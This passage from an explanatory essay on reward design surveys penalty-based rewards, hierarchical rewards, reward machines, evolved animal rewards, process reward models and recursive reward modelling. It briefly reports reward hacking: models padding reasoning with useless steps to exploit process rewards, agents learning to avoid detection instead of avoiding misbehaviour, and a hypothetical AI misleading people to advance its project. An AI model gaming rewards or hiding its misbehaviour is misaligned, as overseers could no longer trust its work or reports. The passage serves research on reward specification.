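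Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a penalty for misbehaviour. Designers can only punish the misbehaviour they detect, so in practice a reward function that punishes an agent for misbehaving is the same as one that punishes it for getting caught, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second a bad one. This applies to learned rewards too, as the robot with the gripper showed. He also doubts that an agent would be safe just because it had learned what a particular person wants at the moment and wanted the same.

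His argument is mainly about future agents that learn more like brains do, and he accepts that few researchers expect the field to return to such agents. But the rubric experiments raise a similar design problem for language models. Although Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge applied the rubrics well, the responses still got worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover.

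## Does splitting a task into parts with their own rewards help?

A designer can divide a task into parts and give each its own reward, instead of writing or learning one reward function for the whole task. These hierarchical rewards might make good behaviour easier to find, make the reward easier to write, or let an agent reuse in one task what it learned in another. A division can provide one of these benefits without the others, though people often treat them as a single benefit.

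In the earlier row of 20 rooms, for example, an agent that picks doors at random reaches the reward about once in a trillion attempts. If the designer adds a reward for leaving room 10, the agent needs about a million attempts (4^10) to get through the first half and another million for the second. This makes exploration about 500,000 times faster, but it also makes the reward function a few bits longer, because it has to specify room 10. The agent may also learn nothing that is useful in any other building.

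### Managers and workers

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) divides a maze into quarters, and each quarter into smaller quarters, down to single squares. Each region has a manager, a small learner with its own Q-values. Its inputs are a command from the level above and the agent's position in slightly finer detail, and its output is a command for the level below. The command is either to move north, south, east or west into the next region, or to search for the goal inside the present one. At the lowest level, the commands are ordinary steps.

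A manager earns reward for carrying out the command it was given, even if the command was a mistake. If it does something else, it earns nothing, even if the agent reaches the goal as a result. The lower levels can therefore learn to get around the maze before the agent has ever found the goal.

On a 32 × 32 maze, this system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first because it wasted many steps on impossible commands, but later it learned much faster. It also learned much faster when the researchers moved the goal, since the lower levels had already learned to travel between regions. Dayan and Hinton did little to tune either method, so the exact size of the difference doesn't mean much.

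Dividing the task also had drawbacks. In one square, the agent tended to go north although going south was better. The lower levels also had to learn to obey every command, including ones that no good route to the goal would use. That effort is wasted if the goal never changes, so Dayan and Hinton expected the method to be more useful when it does.

### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, let an agent choose a whole course of action at once, which they call an option. It has three components:

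- the states in which the agent can start it
- a policy to follow while it lasts
- a rule that gives the chance of stopping in each state

The option "open the door", for example, might be available wherever there is a door, and end when the door is open.

One test of options used a grid with four rooms connected by hallways. Eight ready-made options each took the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. A planner then worked backwards from a goal in one of the hallways. With these options, it had accurate values for every square after two rounds, whereas with single steps it had only reached squares within two steps of the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the planner needed single steps as well as the hallway options.

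Options improve an agent's search for high-reward behavior, but they can't raise the highest possible reward, because the agent could always take the same steps one at a time. In this test, the designers also helped a lot by supplying both the options' routes to the hallways and accurate predictions of where each option would end.

In a later experiment, the agent learned the routes itself. Each option had a reward of 1 for reaching its hallway and 0 for leaving the room any other way. The agent learned all eight options at once by wandering at random, since any step could provide evidence about several of them. But Sutton and colleagues assumed that someone had chosen the hallways as subgoals, and did not address where subgoals come from.

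### Fetching coffee with a reward machine

A reward machine adds a small memory to the reward function. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of an agent that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations, which would break them. The machine has four states:

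| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee yet | agent reaches the coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀: no coffee yet | agent breaks a decoration | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁: carrying coffee | agent reaches the office | u₃ | 1 |
| u₁: carrying coffee | agent breaks a decoration | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂: something is broken | anything | u₂ | 0 |
| u₃: coffee delivered | anything | u₃ | 0 |

After each step the agent takes, a separate function detects which events have occurred and passes them to the machine. If none of the listed events has occurred, the machine stays in the same state and the reward is 0. The agent chooses its next action based on its position and the machine's state.

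To see why the memory is necessary, suppose there are only three squares in a row, with the office on the left, the agent in the middle and the coffee on the right. The run ends at the office. A memoryless reward depends only on the current step, so it gives the same amount a for entering the office with or without coffee. Let L be the discounted reward for the two steps to the coffee and back. The designer wants one trip for coffee to beat going straight to the office, so

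L + γ²a > a

If we multiply both sides by γ² and then add L, we get

L + γ²L + γ⁴a > L + γ²a

which means that two trips beat one. By the same reasoning, three trips beat two, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a = 1 and L = 0.3, the agent earns 1 for going straight to the office, 1.11 after one trip, 1.20 after two, and 1.58 if it goes back and forth forever. No memoryless reward can make a single trip the best choice. With the reward machine, going straight to the office earns 0, one trip earns 0.81 and two trips earn 0.66.

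The policy needs the memory too, because the agent should go right from the middle square before it has the coffee and left afterwards. Two bits are enough to record which of the four states the machine is in. A one-state machine can express any memoryless reward, and more states allow sequences, loops and conditions. But a reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep an unlimited count of how often something has happened.

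The learner can also use the machine's structure. Suppose the agent enters the office before it finds the coffee. An ordinary learner only finds out that this earned nothing. The method of Toro Icarte and colleagues also works out what the reward would have been in each of the machine's other states, so the agent starts learning the way to the office before it has carried coffee there. In tests with four office tasks, this method quickly learned optimal policies. Ordinary Q-learning had not found optimal policies by the end of training, and methods based on options settled on worse policies.

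*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) explains why options can do worse. An option with a bonus for getting coffee as soon as possible will go to the nearest coffee machine. Suppose the nearest machine is 3 steps away and 12 steps from the office, while another is 5 steps away and 4 steps from the office. The option picks the first machine because that maximizes its own bonus, but the delivery then takes 15 steps instead of 9. The reward machine avoids this because it rewards only the delivery, not getting the coffee.

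### What the designer still has to specify

The reward machine for the coffee task has a short table partly because other code detects the events. In the grid, the designer only has to mark a few squares for that code to work. In a real office, someone would have to decide whether a scratched desk counts as broken, which is the same kind of problem that makes ordinary rewards hard to write. Once the detectors exist, though, a reward machine for delivering the post takes only a few more lines.

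The earlier counting argument applies to divided tasks as well. If the designer divides the 1,000-room building into ten wings of 100 rooms, an arbitrary policy table takes 200 bits for each wing, and the total is still 2,000. Similarly, it takes 10 bits to name one square in a 32 × 32 maze, or 2 bits to name a quarter at each of five levels, which also makes 10. If the parts of a task allow N₁, N₂ and N₃ possibilities, the whole allows their product, and

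log₂(N₁N₂N₃) = log₂ N₁ + log₂ N₂ + log₂ N₃

**Dividing a task therefore doesn't reduce the number of bits a designer has to convey, unless the parts repeat or the agent already knows them.** If all ten wings have the same layout and the agent should behave the same way in each, 200 bits and a short instruction to repeat them are enough. If an agent already has 1,024 skills, the designer can pick one with 10 bits, however complicated that skill's policy is. The rest of the information must have come from earlier training.

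Smaller parts may still be easier for a person to write and test, even if the total number of bits is the same. But some requirements concern how the parts fit together. For example, the policies for two wings of a building might each look sensible but send the agent into the other wing, so it walks back and forth forever.

Splitting a task also creates more rewards to get wrong. For example, if the coffee detector only weighs the cup, the agent could earn that reward by filling the cup with water. If each of ten sub-rewards has an independent 5% chance of containing a flaw the agent can exploit, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them does.

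### Rewards inside an animal

Animals seem to have many separate rewards for things that help them survive. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used a computer search to find the internal rewards that would serve a simulated animal best. The animal lived on a grid with food and water, the same grid that Booth and colleagues later gave to experts. Its fitness was the number of steps on which it wasn't hungry, so water helped only by allowing it to eat.

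They tried 3,240 reward functions, each made up of four numbers, and measured the average fitness of agents that learned from each one over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best reward function was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry animal gets 0.04 less reward when it is also thirsty, although thirst doesn't count towards fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone included a penalty like this. But only a narrow range of penalties worked well. When the penalty was too large, the animals drank more often and ended up less fit.

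The experts in the later study also tried to guide the agent with extra rewards, and often made it perform worse. The search had the advantage of testing thousands of rewards against the true measure of success. The extra reward helped because the animals had to learn quickly. With unlimited time, they should have been able to learn from hunger alone, but the steps they spent learning also counted toward their fitness.

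In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues define an optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness across a range of environments. They conclude that no sharp line separates rewards for things like food from rewards for things like play or exploration, which contribute less directly to reproductive success. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates agents without a central search. The agents inherit slightly altered reward functions from their parents, use those functions to learn, and die of hunger or old age. In all these experiments, the researchers had to define fitness or the conditions for survival, but they left the rewards for intermediate steps to the search.

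The best reward may also differ between parts of the same brain. Byrnes's essay, also called *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), gives the example of a young songbird that can judge how good its song sounds and has to learn both how to sing and how much time to spend practising. If better singing brings more reward, a bad singer has little reason to practise, but if worse singing does, the bird will practise and learn to sing badly.

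Suppose the quality of a bird's song, q, is between 0 and 1, and looking for food has a reward of 0.3. If the reward for singing is q, a beginner with q = 0.1 gets more reward from looking for food. But the brain can send q as a reward to the area that controls the song, and 1 − q to the area that decides whether to practise. The reward for practising is then 0.9 for the beginner and drops below 0.3 once q is above 0.7. According to Byrnes, who cites research on birds' brains, birds evolved a solution of this kind.

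Even with a single reward signal, a bird that planned far ahead might practise for the sake of future reward. But a beginner has never sung well, so it can't predict that reward from experience. Rewarding improvement wouldn't help either, because a bird that improved slowly would get very little reward.

Byrnes suggests something similar for a future AI that invents solar panels. The part that chooses what to tell people could have its own reward for clear and honest communication, with no credit for better solar panels. Otherwise the AI might learn to mislead people whenever that helped its project. He has no detailed plan for this and warns that parts with different rewards might try to trick each other.

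### Scoring the steps of a solution

With language models, the most common way to divide a reward is to score each reasoning step. A process reward model receives a question and the solution so far, and outputs a score for the latest step. If a 20-step solution first goes wrong at step 18, a reward for the final answer makes all 20 steps less likely, while a process reward can give credit for the first 17.

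For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems. A process reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of a set of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers. But OpenAI used the reward models' scores to choose among finished solutions, and didn't use them to train the model that wrote the solutions.

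DeepSeek tried process rewards while developing R1 and decided against them for three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels take too much work. And a model trained on process rewards will learn to exploit them, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek did find process rewards useful for ranking answers and guiding search, but in its experiments the gains during training weren't worth the extra computation.

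*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) avoids the first two problems by using only labels for final answers. It trains a second language model to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and gives each token the reward

r = β log [π(token) / π₀(token)]

where π is the probability the second model gives the token, π₀ is the probability from a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. Training reached the same reward with 40% as many steps as training on final answers alone. The designer provides no extra information about what makes a good step, so the benefit is faster learning and not an easier specification.

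*Stop Summation* (2025) examined how models exploit process rewards, which score each step of a solution. If each acceptable step earns 0.9, three steps earn a total of 2.7 and ten earn 9, so a model can earn more by adding steps that contribute nothing. In these experiments, training on the sum soon collapsed. Training on the lowest score among the remaining steps worked much better, and matched the results of training on final-answer checks in 30% as many training steps. The best model combined process rewards with automatic checks on about a tenth of the problems.

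The results discussed earlier are also mixed. Gernitis found no clear advantage in rewarding reasoning steps, while Hübotter and colleagues got better results by using error messages to score each token. Detailed rewards seem to work best when they come from a reliable check on the whole solution, but they are then less like separate rewards for separate parts.

### Helping people judge the parts

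People can also divide the work of judging an answer. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed this for tasks that are too difficult for people to evaluate alone. Their method, recursive reward modelling, works as follows:

1. People train assistants on tasks that they can judge themselves, using a reward model.
2. The assistants help people to evaluate the work of a more capable agent.
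3. That feedback trains the reward model for the more capable agent.
4. The new agent can then help people to evaluate a still more difficult task.

Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. A person would take far too long to read thousands of drafts, but assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the person would use these reports to score each draft. This assumes that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it, much as a proposed setting of the 100 switches is easier to check than to find.

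Leike and colleagues point out that the division has to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the novel is original, the writer might learn to copy existing books. They suggest having one assistant propose a way to divide the evaluation and another look for gaps in it. They leave open whether mistakes build up from one level to the next. If each level preserved 95% of correct judgements and nothing corrected the rest, about 77% would remain correct after five levels.

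OpenAI tried a related method in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A language model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised the summaries, until there was one for the whole book. People could judge most of this work without reading the entire book. About 5% of the final summaries were as good as ones written by people, but many read like a list of events, and a summary could lack coherence even if each part was accurate.

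OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), it found more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People who worked with it reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone. This is closer to the original proposal, because the model helps a person decide what the reward should be.

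DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) replaced much of the human judgement with more models. One model wrote mathematical proofs, a second graded them and described their faults, and a third checked whether those faults were real. Human experts graded proofs to start the process. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Proofs suit this approach because people largely agree on what makes one correct. An assistant's mistakes would be much harder to notice on the research proposals in the *TASTE* benchmark, because even experts often disagreed about them.
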